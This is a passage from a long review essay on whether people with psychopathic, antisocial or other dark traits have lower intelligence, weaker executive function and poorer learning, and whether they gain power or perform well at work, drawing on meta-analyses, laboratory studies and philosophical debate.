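The forum argument is right that people with antisocial personality disorder tend to score lower on intelligence tests, but a correlation of -0.13 is far too weak to make intelligent people with the disorder rare. The argument is also specifically about non-verbal intelligence, for which Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of -0.01, from only three studies. Young people with conduct disorder, a pattern of aggression, theft and serious rule-breaking, did score lower on non-verbal tests, with a correlation of -0.16.

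The measured link with low intelligence is stronger for a diagnosis based on misconduct than for psychopathy, as one might expect, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Rule-breaking might lower test scores. Someone who plays truant, gets suspended or goes to prison misses schooling, and schooling raises intelligence scores. The small link between psychopathy and lower intelligence scores comes mostly from verbal tests, which depend heavily on vocabulary and school knowledge. If missed schooling explains the link, a callous person who stayed in school would not score lower.

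*Examining the Association Between Childhood Cognitive Ability and Psychopathic Traits* reports on 292 London men who took ability tests as children and were assessed for psychopathic traits at 48. Lower childhood ability weakly predicted callousness, an impulsive lifestyle and antisocial behaviour, but not manipulativeness or superficial charm. Prison in adulthood can't have lowered childhood test scores, so it can't explain this link. Early trouble at school could have lowered them, or the same genes might affect both ability and psychopathic traits. Low ability might also lead some children into trouble, as one version of the forum argument proposes.

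### Callousness and charm

The Psychopathy Checklist divides psychopathy into four groups of traits. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that the interpersonal traits, which include charm, grandiosity and manipulation, had a correlation of 0.14 with overall intelligence. The affective traits, which include callousness and lack of remorse, had a correlation of -0.16. The two correlations nearly cancel out, so the combined score for both groups had a correlation of only 0.01.

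The evidence that manipulative people are more intelligent is weak. The interpersonal traits had correlations of only -0.03 with verbal intelligence and 0.05 with non-verbal intelligence, and it would be odd for them to correlate with overall intelligence but with neither part of it. The figures probably differ because they come from different sets of studies. Michels found no link between these traits and intelligence. Boldness shows a similar mismatch, with a correlation of 0.15 for overall intelligence but only about 0.05 for each part.

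The result for callousness is more consistent, with correlations of -0.18 for verbal and -0.12 for non-verbal tests. It is also stronger evidence against the view that harmful aims and ability are unrelated, since callousness is the part of psychopathy closest to having such aims. But callous people are often impulsive too, and impulsive traits had a correlation of -0.19 with verbal intelligence. If the two overlap as much as meanness and disinhibition did in Persson and Lilienfeld's sample, holding impulsivity constant would reduce the correlation between callousness and verbal intelligence from -0.18 to about -0.09. The small remaining deficit might come from callousness itself or from something associated with it, such as a deprived childhood.

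### Planning and holding back

Executive function matters more to a schemer than vocabulary does. Psychologists test executive function with short tasks. In a go/no-go task, a person presses a button for most signals but must hold back for one particular signal. In the Tower of London, they plan how to rearrange coloured balls on pegs in as few moves as possible. Other tasks require people to switch between rules or repeat a list of numbers backwards.

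*Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart et al., 2024) pooled 50 articles covering 5,694 adults. Psychopathy was associated with scores 0.23 standard deviations lower across all executive function tasks, equivalent to a correlation of about -0.11. The deficit was 0.20 for holding back impulses and 0.50 for planning. Smaller studies found larger planning deficits, which suggests that some weak results went unpublished, so the true planning deficit is probably smaller. The deficits in switching and working memory, 0.12 and 0.13, were not statistically significant. *Psychopathy and response inhibition* (Gillespie, Lee et al., 2022) found a similarly small deficit in holding back impulses across 17 studies that used go/no-go tasks or asked people to cancel an action they had already begun.

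The deficits look quite different once boldness, meanness and disinhibition are separated. These figures from Burghart and colleagues are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean worse performance:

| Skill | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.06 | -0.05 | -0.29 |
| Holding back impulses | 0.01 | -0.06 | -0.29 |
| Planning | 0.09 | -0.11 | -0.46 |
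| Switching tasks | 0.25 | 0.09 | -0.15 |
| Working memory | 0.27 | -0.05 | -0.34 |

Nearly all of the deficit is associated with disinhibition. Burghart and colleagues mention both meanness and disinhibition when they discuss consistent deficits, but their estimates for meanness are close to zero, and the estimate for meanness on switching tasks is positive. Only 14 studies measured these components, so the margins of error are wide. Across all tasks, the effect of meanness could plausibly be between -0.26 and 0.15.

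The difference between the traits is less clear in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist or similar scales. Across all tasks, the interpersonal and affective traits were associated with a deficit of 0.18, and the impulsive and antisocial traits with a deficit of 0.23. The planning deficits were 0.39 and 0.52 respectively, but these figures come from only three studies. Many participants were offenders, who are often both callous and impulsive, so a planning deficit caused by impulsivity would also appear in callous participants.

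Some of the link with disinhibition may be circular. In two of the larger samples, totaling 794 people, participants rated their own everyday self-control on questionnaires instead of doing timed tasks. Someone who describes themselves as impulsive on a psychopathy questionnaire will naturally do so again on a self-control questionnaire.

Antisocial behaviour is linked to a larger deficit in executive functioning than psychopathy is. Burghart and colleagues report that *Executive functioning in antisocial behavior* (Jansen and Franse, 2024) found effects about twice as large. They think boldness, which distinguishes psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder, offsets some of the deficit in psychopathic people. A simpler explanation is that a diagnosis based on misconduct picks out people with poor self-control.

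### Reading feelings and sharing them

A manipulator needs cognitive empathy, the ability to know what other people feel. Psychologists distinguish this from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. A callous person has little affective empathy by definition but may still have cognitive empathy. Such a person might see at once that a colleague is frightened, feel no distress, and even find the fear useful.

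It is less clear how often people with psychopathic traits retain a normal ability to recognize what others feel. *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) describes extensive emotional impairments in psychopathy but notes that studies of empathy had given inconsistent results. People with more psychopathic traits tend to do worse on tests of emotional intelligence with scored answers. These tests often ask how best to handle someone's feelings as well as what those feelings are, so a callous person might know that a grieving friend wants comfort but lose marks for choosing a colder answer.

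Machiavellians show no special talent for reading other people either. O'Boyle and colleagues cite a review that found Machiavellianism unrelated to emotional intelligence or to the ability to work out what others are thinking, and individual studies that found no link or a small negative one. Ordinary skill may be enough for most manipulation, since the victim usually isn't expecting it.

As psychopathy rises, concern for others drops much more sharply than ability does. In Nero and colleagues' giving experiment, psychopathy was linked far more strongly to selfishness than to intelligence, where the correlation was -0.07, even allowing for the many extreme scorers in their sample. This shows that people can care much less about others without losing much general ability, although giving away less money is not quite the same as failing to share a feeling.

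Questionnaires about one's own emotional skill, with items such as "I can tell how my friends are feeling", are a poor way to study this question because people with dark traits may judge themselves badly. Narcissists, for example, consider themselves exceptionally bright, but O'Boyle and colleagues note that neither their test performance nor other people's opinions support this. They could easily overrate their emotional skill in the same way. A callous person might instead report little understanding of feelings because they seldom bother to notice them. Neither answer would show how well the person would read a face if they had something to gain.

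### Do observers overrate psychopathic people?

Psychopathic people may seem especially clever to others even if they aren't. *Dangerously Intelligent* (Silverio, Lyons and Burton, 2023) cites a study in which mock or real jurors who saw a murderer as psychopathic also saw the murderer as intelligent, and another in which members of the public believed psychopaths had superior intelligence. But people who met psychopathic people face to face did not rate them as particularly high or low in intelligence.

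Silverio and colleagues gave 458 people, mostly women, 12 short sketches of characters who were callous, impulsive or low in those traits. Participants judged how likely each character was to have a high IQ and to have gone to university. They rated the impulsive characters as the least intelligent, the callous characters as more intelligent, and the characters with few psychopathic traits as the most intelligent. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy themselves gave the callous characters higher intelligence ratings.

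So people may associate brilliance with the word "psychopath", because of films and novels, more than with callous behaviour. However, the sketches could not convey charm or confidence, and going to university is a rough guide to intelligence. Cleckley formed his high opinion of his patients by talking to them, and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues suggest that the patients' charm and manipulativeness may have influenced him.

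### What a short test leaves out

A low score can reflect a lack of effort. Prisoners often have little reason to please an examiner, and a person who cares nothing for other people's approval has even less. Some of the small deficits may therefore come from people who could have done better but whose aims conflicted with the examiner's. Scores can also be misleadingly high, since a person may concentrate well for an hour because someone is watching.

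Burghart and colleagues deliberately excluded tasks involving rewards, punishments or strong emotion, on which they expect psychopathic people to do worse. Their results therefore don't show how well psychopathic people plan when money is at stake, or whether they learn from punishment.

In these tests, the examiner also sets the goal, explains the rules, removes distractions and says when the task is over. A go/no-go task requires someone to hold back from pressing a button for a moment, while an embezzler may have to leave an unlocked safe alone for months. Someone could do well on all of these tests and still drop a plan after a few weeks because they got bored.

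## Do psychopathic people pursue their own aims consistently?

In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), Cleckley described patients who reasoned well but made a mess of their lives. They would achieve some success and then throw it away for a trivial gain. His 16 characteristics of a psychopath, reproduced on Fandom's psychology wiki, include charm and good intelligence, but also poor judgement, failure to learn from experience, antisocial behaviour without an adequate motive, and "failure to follow any life plan". *Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a similar description from 1835, in which the doctor J. C. Prichard wrote of people able to reason on any subject but unable to behave "with decency and propriety in the business of life".

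If Cleckley was right, psychopathic people may have normal ability and still lack coherence. But his book focused on hospital patients, as a guide from Hostos Community College points out, and a callous person whose plans were going well would seldom end up in hospital. *The Great American Disorder* (2026) recounts that Cleckley came close to calling psychopathy a form of psychosis in the first edition of his book and changed his mind in later ones.

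By contrast, *Personality Traits and Producer Behavior* calls psychopathic people "completely rational" and consistent in serving their own interests. The philosopher Wonderly writes that some psychopaths evade prosecution and reach positions of wealth and power, although they are also quick to anger.

The standard checklist can't be used to tell whether psychopathic people pursue their own aims consistently, because one of its 20 items is a lack of realistic long-term goals, so high scorers tend to lack such goals by definition. But each item is worth up to two points, so someone could score zero for lack of long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility, poor behavioural controls and proneness to boredom, and still reach the cut-off of 30 with full marks on everything else. The survey of 591 adults described earlier, which was done outside hospitals and prisons, found only a weak link between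 meanness and trouble setting and pursuing goals once disinhibition was held constant.

Laboratory tasks show more directly how people pursue a goal. Most of the experiments below used the checklist's four groups of traits or similar groupings. The affective traits are closest to meanness, and the impulsive and antisocial traits are closest to disinhibition. The interpersonal traits overlap only partly with boldness.

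### Learning to avoid punishment

*Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (Jurjako and Malatesti, 2016) describes the classic experiment that the psychologist David Lykken ran in 1957. Participants went through a "mental maze" of 20 decision points, each with four levers. Only one lever led to the next point, and one of the other three gave an electric shock. Participants could therefore learn to avoid the shocks even before learning the correct route. Psychopathic participants kept pressing the shock levers more than others did. Psychologists call this a failure of *passive avoidance*, which means learning to withhold a response that brings punishment. According to *Threat processing and psychopathy*, the same participants had weaker skin reactions to a signal that a shock was coming, which led to the theory that psychopaths lack fear.

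A later study, *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders*, compared violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder, some with psychopathy and some without, to people who had not offended. Responding to certain stimuli lost participants between 1 and 2,000 points, instead of giving them a shock, and they had to learn which ones. Both groups of offenders tended to respond to these stimuli more often than the non-offenders did, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Group membership accounted for about 9% of the variation in errors. With only 65 people in the analysis, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

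Callousness seems to affect learning most when the punishment is painful. *Psychopathic traits linked to distinct cognitive disruptions in learning* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dimana Atanassova and colleagues asked 108 adults to choose repeatedly between a familiar option and new ones. In some conditions participants won or lost money, and in others they received a reward chosen to suit them or a painful shock. People with stronger affective traits, such as callousness, learned less from the shocks but more from the personal rewards. People with stronger interpersonal traits, such as charm and manipulativeness, showed the reverse pattern, so they may learn well from punishment.

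Even where learning is unusual, it may not change what people achieve. Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, gave two groups of Japanese students, 43 and 55 people, a task in which they earned rewards or avoided losses by responding or holding back. Psychopathic traits made no difference to how well they performed. Oba and colleagues then fitted a standard model of learning, in which a person's estimate V of what an option is worth changes after each result according to

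new V = V + α × (result − V)

The learning rate α determines how much a person changes their estimate after one result. Someone who expects to lose 10 points and loses nothing would move from −10 to −5 if α were 0.5, but only to −9 if α were 0.1. Students with strong psychopathic traits had a lower α when they had just avoided a loss. They seem to have learned less from these results, although the effect was too small to show up in their scores.

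### When a winning choice starts to lose

Carrying out a plan also requires noticing when it has stopped working. Joseph Newman and colleagues tested this in 1987 with a card game. Players start with ten chips and decide before each card whether to play or quit. A face card (here including aces) wins a chip and a number card loses one. Most early cards win, but the chance of losing rises by ten percentage points after every ten cards, until the last ten cards all lose.

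If the chance of losing in a card game starts at 10% and rises every ten cards, the first ten cards bring an average profit of eight chips, the next ten bring six, and so on. The best strategy is to quit after 40 to 50 cards, with about 30 chips. Someone who plays all 100 cards ends up with none. Adult psychopaths, and children with psychopathic tendencies, kept playing longer than other people as their losses mounted. When they could see their running total and had to pause before each choice, the psychopathic players did as well as everyone else.

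In a *reversal* task, the rules change without warning. *The role of serotonin 1B in the representation of outcomes* describes the usual version, in which one picture in a pair wins 100 points and the other loses 100, until the two swap. Psychopathic people usually do adapt, but they make more errors first. In the study of violent offenders, the two offender groups averaged about 14 and 16 reversal errors, compared with about 10 for non-offenders. The offenders with psychopathy did no worse than those without it, which suggests that the problem is linked to a history of serious antisocial behaviour rather than to callousness. People with addiction or attention disorders also have trouble with reversals, according to *Fronto-temporal white matter connectivity predicts reversal learning errors*, and many prisoners have used drugs heavily. However, *The role of serotonin 1B* reports learning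 deficits in people with strong psychopathic traits whether or not they have antisocial behaviour problems.

Antisocial people may also be quick to see change where there is none. In Atanassova's experiment, people with stronger antisocial traits expected the link between choices and results to shift much faster than it did. *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2025) explains that it makes sense to revise estimates quickly when the world is changing and slowly when it is stable. A person who always expects change will tend to abandon good strategies after a little bad luck. Such a person would seem to have no life plan, even if their aims never changed.

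Another well-known test is the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks, every ten cards pay $1,000 in play money but take back $1,250. In the other two, every ten cards pay only $500 but take back $250. Early studies found that psychopathic participants kept drawing from the $1,000 decks and lost more. But Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Psychopathy and Decision-Making*, found no general link between psychopathy and performance on this task among offenders in a Chinese prison. In a dice game with known odds, only the antisocial traits of psychopathy were linked to riskier choices.

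### Smaller rewards now or larger ones later

Throwing away a career for a petty theft looks like an extreme preference for immediate rewards. Psychologists measure this preference, called *delay discounting*, by offering choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. In the usual model, a reward A that is D days away has a present value of

V = A / (1 + kD)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. This has the same form as the equation that Nero and colleagues used for generosity, with delay in place of social distance.

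The formula also implies that some people will reverse their choices as a reward gets closer. Suppose someone with a k of 0.07 can have $50 on one date or $100 thirty days later. When both dates are months away, they prefer the $100 and plan to wait. Once the $50 is less than 30 − 1/k days away, or about 16 days, they prefer the $50 and give in. Someone with a k of 0.03 would wait for the $100 even on the day the $50 became available. Steep discounters therefore abandon more of their own plans, which is close to what Cleckley described.

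*Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy* (West, Psederska and colleagues, 2023) studied 479 Bulgarian adults, whose average k was 0.07. Participants had a psychopathy interview, answered 27 questions about money with delays of up to six months, and completed several other measures of impulsivity. The table shows how strongly three of these measures predicted each group of traits with the other measures held constant. The scale is similar to that of a correlation.

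| Psychopathic traits | Steeper delay discounting | Acting rashly in a good mood | Responding when one should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| Affective | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Impulsive lifestyle | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Antisocial | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

The links with discounting are reliable but small. If they were ordinary correlations, someone in the top half on any of these traits would have about a 54% or 55% chance of discounting more steeply than the median person. The links are almost equally strong for callous and impulsive traits, but West and colleagues analysed each group of traits separately, so callous people who discounted steeply may have done so because they were also impulsive. More than half the participants were former drug users, but accounting for this made little difference to the results.

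Rashness in a good mood has a much stronger link with every group of traits. The questionnaire includes statements such as "When I am really ecstatic I tend to get out of control". Someone like this may be most likely to wreck a plan when it is going well, which fits Cleckley's stories better than a general inability to wait does. However, this evidence comes from people's descriptions of themselves, while the discounting and response measures come from specific choices.

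Studies of prisoners have produced conflicting results. *Value preference in forensic population*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which psychopathic inmates with low anxiety discounted delayed rewards less than other low-anxiety inmates did, but only when the choices led to real rewards. The reviewers rated the study's quality as poor, and it reported no effect size, so it is weak evidence that some psychopaths are unusually patient. It does suggest that choices about hypothetical money may not show how people behave when the rewards are real.

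Steep discounting isn't always a failure of self-control, either. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) traces it to the disadvantages of waiting or to doubt about whether the reward will arrive. Doubt alone can produce the formula. Suppose a perfectly patient person thinks a promised payment of A could fall through at any time, at a rate of λ per day. The chance that it survives D days is e^(−λD). If the person is unsure about λ, and their guesses follow an exponential distribution with an average of k, the expected value of the payment is A/(1 + kD).

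Such a person would take the $50 today, but if they had already planned to wait for the $100, they would keep waiting, since each day without a mishap would make the later payment look safer. The money questionnaire would give this person and an impulsive one the same k. Someone who grew up among unreliable people, or who expects everything to change, as Atanassova's antisocial participants did, could have good reason to take the money now.

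### Attention or fear

Newman thinks these results occur because psychopathic people concentrate so hard on a goal that they miss whatever is outside their focus. Most people automatically notice a warning while doing something else, and stop to consider it. A psychopathic card player who is thinking about winning the next chip fails to notice that they have begun to lose more often. Newman calls this a failure of *response modulation*.

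In the rival account, which follows Lykken, the cause is a lack of fear. Someone who doesn't fear a shock or a loss has less reason to avoid it. James Blair developed a more general version, in which emotional systems in the brain mark options as good or bad, but do so poorly in psychopathic people.

Several findings favour Newman. When a task involves only punishment, psychopathic participants learn to avoid it as well as others do. If they were fearless, they should fail at this too. They can also ignore distractions better than others. In one experiment, participants had to identify a letter flanked by letters that called for the opposite response. When a cue showed in advance where the main letter would appear, the flanking letters slowed psychopathic participants less than they slowed others. This advantage disappeared when the cue also pointed out the flanking letters.

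*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples with 7,340 people and found a correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and the failures that Newman predicts. At that correlation, someone in the top half on psychopathy has about a 56% chance of a larger failure than the median person. The link held for both the emotional and the impulsive sides of psychopathy. It also held for tasks with no emotional content, which a simple lack of fear would not explain. But the review found signs that weaker results had gone unpublished, and it concluded that Newman's account conflicts with other well-established findings. Defenders of the account replied that the review had confused the theory with the tasks used to test it.

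The fear account also has mixed support. Its simplest form predicts trouble with punishment but not with reward, but Blair and colleagues (2006) found that psychopathic people made worse decisions about both. PsyPost describes a study of 62 men in which the more psychopathic ones felt regret after a bad choice but had trouble learning from it. Fear explains Atanassova's results better, since callous people learned less from pain in particular. *Addressing the Complex Links between Psychopathy and Childhood Maltreatment* connects low fear with both boldness and meanness, and disinhibition with poor control. There may be no single fault behind poor performance on all the tasks.

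The two accounts have different implications for whether a psychopathic person is coherent. On Newman's account, such a person holds on to a goal too firmly and fails because they miss signs of danger. That is a serious weakness in a spy or an embezzler, but it is different from the aimlessness Cleckley described. It is also fairly easy to fix, at least in the laboratory, by making people pause and look at their results.

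### Are psychopaths irrational?

Philosophers care about these experiments because psychopaths look like a test case for theories of morality. Rationalists think that moral judgement depends on reason, so they expect a psychopath's reasoning to be flawed. Sentimentalists such as Shaun Nichols think that moral judgement depends on emotion, and see psychopaths as people who reason well but lack the feelings that would make them care. The rationalist view resembles Socrates's claim that injustice leaves a person unable to act effectively.

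Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett, who take the rationalist side, question whether psychopaths are rational even about their own interests. Maibom starts from Kant's principle that a rational person who wants an end also intends to use the necessary means in their power. Participants in the maze and gambling experiments want to do well, which requires avoiding the punished levers and the bad decks. Psychopathic participants often fail to avoid them, so Maibom concludes that they are irrational by their own standards.

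Jurjako and Malatesti reply that a means isn't in someone's power if they don't know about it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a person orders a gin and tonic and is unknowingly served petrol. Drinking it is a mistake, but it isn't irrational. They also imagine a colour-blind person who has to respond to yellow circles and avoid red squares on a green screen. When the rule reverses, this person will make many errors because the red squares are hard to see, but that doesn't make them irrational. They argue that psychopathic people are in a similar position on both Newman's and Blair's accounts, because the information that a choice has gone bad never reaches them in a form they can use.

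One obvious objection is that psychopathic people can use the information when someone points it out. They also improve when they have to pause and, in some avoidance tasks, when they can win money. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that changing the instructions or rewards changes which mental processes a person relies on, so success in the easier version doesn't show that the information was available in the harder one. This is a reasonable answer for the pauses, but less so for the money. If people do better when they can win money, perhaps they could have noticed the punishments all along and didn't care enough to try. In that case they weren't irrational either, because they never shared the examiner's goal.

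Brain recordings give Jurjako and Malatesti some support. The brain reacts to a mistake in two stages, first automatically and then consciously. In work by Inti Brazil and colleagues, violent offenders with psychopathy had a normal first stage but a weaker second one, and seemed less aware of their errors. In a reversal task, psychopathic participants did as well as others when they didn't know there was anything to learn, and did worse only when they were deliberately trying to learn.

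Some patients with damage to the front of the brain are more clearly irrational. In reversal tasks, some of them say that the rule has changed and tell themselves what to do, but keep making the wrong choice. Jurjako and Malatesti suggest asking psychopathic participants to describe what they notice during the task, since Maibom's case would be much stronger if they said similar things. The men who felt regret but failed to learn from it may partly support that case, because they apparently knew they had chosen badly. However, the researchers thought these men had trouble comparing what happened with what might have happened.

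Jurjako and Malatesti's argument counts more against calling psychopaths irrational than against expecting them to fail, because a person who doesn't notice that a scheme has stopped working will still be ruined by it. In a later paper on legal responsibility, they develop a point that is more useful for judging ability, which is that the evidence doesn't show failures of reasoning across different situations. The small average effects and the normal results in altered tasks support this.

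Maibom's full definition of rationality also requires that a person's intentions fit together and that the foreseeable results of acting on them fit the underlying aim. Meeting these requirements is much closer to having a life plan, but none of the learning tasks tests for it, so they provide little evidence for or against Cleckley's claim.

The evidence supports Nichols's position somewhat better, since callous people did learn less from pain and more from personal rewards. But if Blair is right that emotions help people recognise bad options, an emotional fault can also make someone worse at looking after themselves. So even if the fault in psychopathy is emotional, a psychopath will not necessarily be an effective villain.

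### Carelessness about others and about oneself

*Psychopathic Agency and Prudential Deficits* (2013) makes the most direct philosophical case that bad aims and poor planning go together. It notes that psychopaths, though egocentric, seem as careless of themselves as of other people, and explores the idea that both problems come from an inability to step back from their own impulses. On this view, someone who never questions a passing desire will act on it even when doing so harms other people or their own future.

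If this is right, concern for others and concern for one's own future should decline together. Concern for others seems to fall faster, but the difference may be modest. In Nero and colleagues' giving experiment, the gap between very high scorers and others was 0.91 standard deviations, and it remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender, income and intelligence. West and colleagues' coefficients for delay discounting correspond to gaps of about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Part of this contrast comes from the extreme scorers in Nero and colleagues' sample, who strengthen the link with selfishness. West and colleagues also held other kinds of impulsivity constant, which probably shrank the link with discounting.

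The component traits separate the two kinds of carelessness more clearly. Only meanness predicted selfishness, while the planning deficit in Burghart's meta-analysis went mainly with disinhibition. In the giving experiment, more intelligent participants were slightly less generous to distant people, so a lack of ability does not explain their reduced concern for others. Some of the teenagers in Cyprus were callous but had no conduct problems. If a single incapacity caused both callousness and recklessness, they should have been reckless too.

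A direct test would measure generosity and patience in the same people, using real money, and compare mean people who are impulsive with mean people who are not. If the mean people who are not impulsive waited for larger rewards as readily as anyone else, the idea of a single incapacity would be hard to defend. However, the longest delay in West's questionnaire is six months, and a life plan has to last decades.

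## Do people with dark traits do better or worse at work and in the pursuit of power?

Careers are among the longest plans people pursue, and they depend on many other people. If callousness makes people lose allies, the effect should show up at work even when their general ability is intact. People often claim that ruthless people get ahead and that they wreck the places they run. Both claims could be true, because getting a position, doing the job well and seeming to do it well are separate outcomes. For example, a charming fund manager might win promotion and glowing reviews while losing clients' money every year.

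Doing a job well also means serving the employer's aims. Employees who don't share those aims may work badly because they don't care, so a poor record at work is weak evidence of low ability. Gaining power is a better test of whether people can get what they want for themselves, at least among those who want power.

### Getting into power

Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders. They call the correlation weak, which psychologists generally use to mean around 0.1. At 0.1, someone in the top half on psychopathic tendencies would have about a 53% chance of also being in the top half on rising to leadership. Credé said in a 2018 Iowa State University news release that they had found "nothing to suggest every executive suite is staffed by psychopaths".

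Boldness may explain much of this small advantage. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014), in *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, surveyed 3,388 people online. Those with more psychopathic traits had more often held leadership and management positions, and the link was strongest for fearless dominance, a trait closely related to boldness. But the participants were mostly readers of a magazine article called "Wisdom from Psychopaths", and they reported their own success. The survey's definition of management included heading a group project, and 63% said they had been managers. Bold people may be more likely than shy people to count a group project as management experience.

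Surveys like this also can't show whether the traits came before the power, since power itself can make people more selfish and aggressive. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage* by using personality questionnaires that students at American universities had filled in before starting their careers. They contacted the former students about 14 years later. The questionnaires measured disagreeableness (a tendency to be quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish), which overlaps with meanness.

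In the first of two studies, 457 people described their influence over decisions, control over subordinates and rank. The second study had 214 people and added ratings from 540 of their co-workers. With extraversion held constant, disagreeableness had almost no link with later power, with coefficients of 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second. Extraversion predicted power, with a coefficient of about 0.25 in both studies.

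The second study suggests why disagreeable people gained no advantage. Participants and co-workers rated four kinds of behaviour at work, and these are the correlations:

| Behaviour | With earlier disagreeableness | With power |
|---|---|---|
| Intimidating others | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Helping and caring about others | -0.23 | 0.36 |
| Building useful alliances | -0.09 | 0.49 |
| Doing the job competently | -0.11 | 0.45 |

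Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they also helped others less, which was associated with having less. Anderson and colleagues estimated the size of each effect by multiplying the link between disagreeableness and a behaviour by the link between that behaviour and power, holding the other behaviour constant. By this estimate, someone one standard deviation more disagreeable than average gains 0.11 standard deviations of power by intimidating others and loses 0.16 by being less generous, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

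These estimates imply that, among equally generous people, more intimidating people had about 0.5 standard deviations more power, and that, among equally intimidating people, more generous people had about 0.7 more. Both figures are much larger than the simple correlations in the table, which understate the benefit of each habit because intimidating people tend to be ungenerous. Someone who both frightened rivals and did favours for colleagues would apparently do best. A callous person could choose to behave that way, but the questionnaire mostly picked up people who were openly unpleasant, so the results are weaker evidence about people who hide ill will behind helpful behaviour.

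Anderson and colleagues measured behaviour at the same time as power, so some participants may have begun to intimidate people only after they gained power. They drew their participants from selective universities and excluded self-employed people from the first study. The combined results of the two studies are consistent with a correlation of up to about 0.1 between disagreeableness and power, so they don't contradict the weak advantage that Landay and colleagues found.

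### Doing the job

*A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) provides the broadest evidence on performance, pooling 245 samples with 43,907 people. Its measures of performance are objective results, such as sales, or ratings by supervisors, colleagues or subordinates. It also covers misconduct, including theft, bullying and unexcused absence.

| Trait | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with misconduct |
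|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | -0.07 | 0.25 |
| Narcissism | -0.03 | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | -0.10 | 0.07 |

O'Boyle and colleagues had already adjusted these figures upward to correct for measurement error, so the raw correlations are even smaller. Together the three traits explained about 1% of the differences in performance but 28% of the differences in misconduct. But some of the link with misconduct may be circular, because certain trait questionnaires ask about arrests and fights, which misconduct scales can also include.

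The psychopathy figures need particular care because much of the data came from police officers, soldiers and prison guards. Of the 146 samples that measured performance or misconduct, 60 came from law enforcement. The main psychopathy scale came from a test that clinicians use with patients, and scores on it varied only 77% as much among workers as in the general reference group. By the range formula given earlier, this narrower spread would have shrunk a correlation of -0.13 to -0.10. O'Boyle and colleagues did not correct for this because they wanted to describe working adults rather than the general population.

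Psychopathy had a weaker link with misconduct in jobs with authority. Perhaps people with psychopathic traits win authority only if they can control themselves. O'Boyle and colleagues also suggest that authority gives such people other outlets. For example, a police officer might never steal from the station but might provoke a suspect to have an excuse for using force.

*The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) collected newer research on psychopathy at work, covering 166 samples and 49,350 people. Hedrih (2026, *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*) reports that people with stronger psychopathic traits performed their tasks less well, helped colleagues less and behaved badly more often. Secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and hostile kind, accounted for most of this. Primary psychopathy, which combines coldness with dominance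 and low anxiety, did less harm. This resembles the results for executive function, where disinhibition accounted for nearly all of the deficit. However, primary psychopathy includes some boldness, which might make up for damage done by coldness.

Landay and colleagues found a weak negative link between psychopathic tendencies and effectiveness among leaders. The negative link was stronger for transformational leadership, which involves inspiring staff and attending to their needs. This is unsurprising, since people with these tendencies care little about others. Harms told Medical News Today that such leaders neither helped nor hurt the company's bottom line, although their subordinates hated them.

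Investment returns are a more objective measure of performance than ratings. Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner studied 101 hedge fund managers in *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* (2017). According to Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, all of them were men at the top of their firms, and their main funds returned an average of 7.27% a year from 2005 to 2015. Ten Brinke watched videos of the managers discussing their strategies and scored signs of each dark trait without knowing how their funds had done. For example, she counted smiling at someone's misfortune and an eerie calm about emotional subjects as signs of psychopathy. Other trained raters largely agreed with her scores.

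Hedge fund managers high in psychopathy had annual returns 0.88 percentage points lower, according to *'Psychotic' Hedge Fund Managers Are the Worst Investors, Study Finds* (Morris, 2017). Over ten years, $1 million would grow to about $2.02 million at the average rate but only $1.86 million at the lower one, which is about 16% less profit. *Contrary to stereotypes, study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors* (Young, 2017) gives similar figures of 15% less for managers one standard deviation above average on psychopathy and 30% less for those two above. Narcissistic managers took more risk to get the same returns, and Machiavellianism made no difference.

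With only 101 managers, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. The decade also included a financial crisis, and psychopathic managers might do better in calmer markets. Losses may also have raised some managers' psychopathy scores, because erratic emotion counted as a sign of psychopathy and a manager whose fund was losing money might well have seemed erratic on camera. Lower returns for clients don't necessarily mean lower pay for managers, who can keep charging fees if they persuade clients to stay. In Nero and colleagues' survey, the incomes of people who scored very high on psychopathy did not differ reliably from other people's.

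### Seeming good at the job

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) studied 203 managers and other professionals whom seven American companies had picked for management training. Paul Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored each participant on the standard psychopathy checklist, leaving out two items about criminal records. The companies separately supplied appraisals, including ratings from people who worked around the participants.

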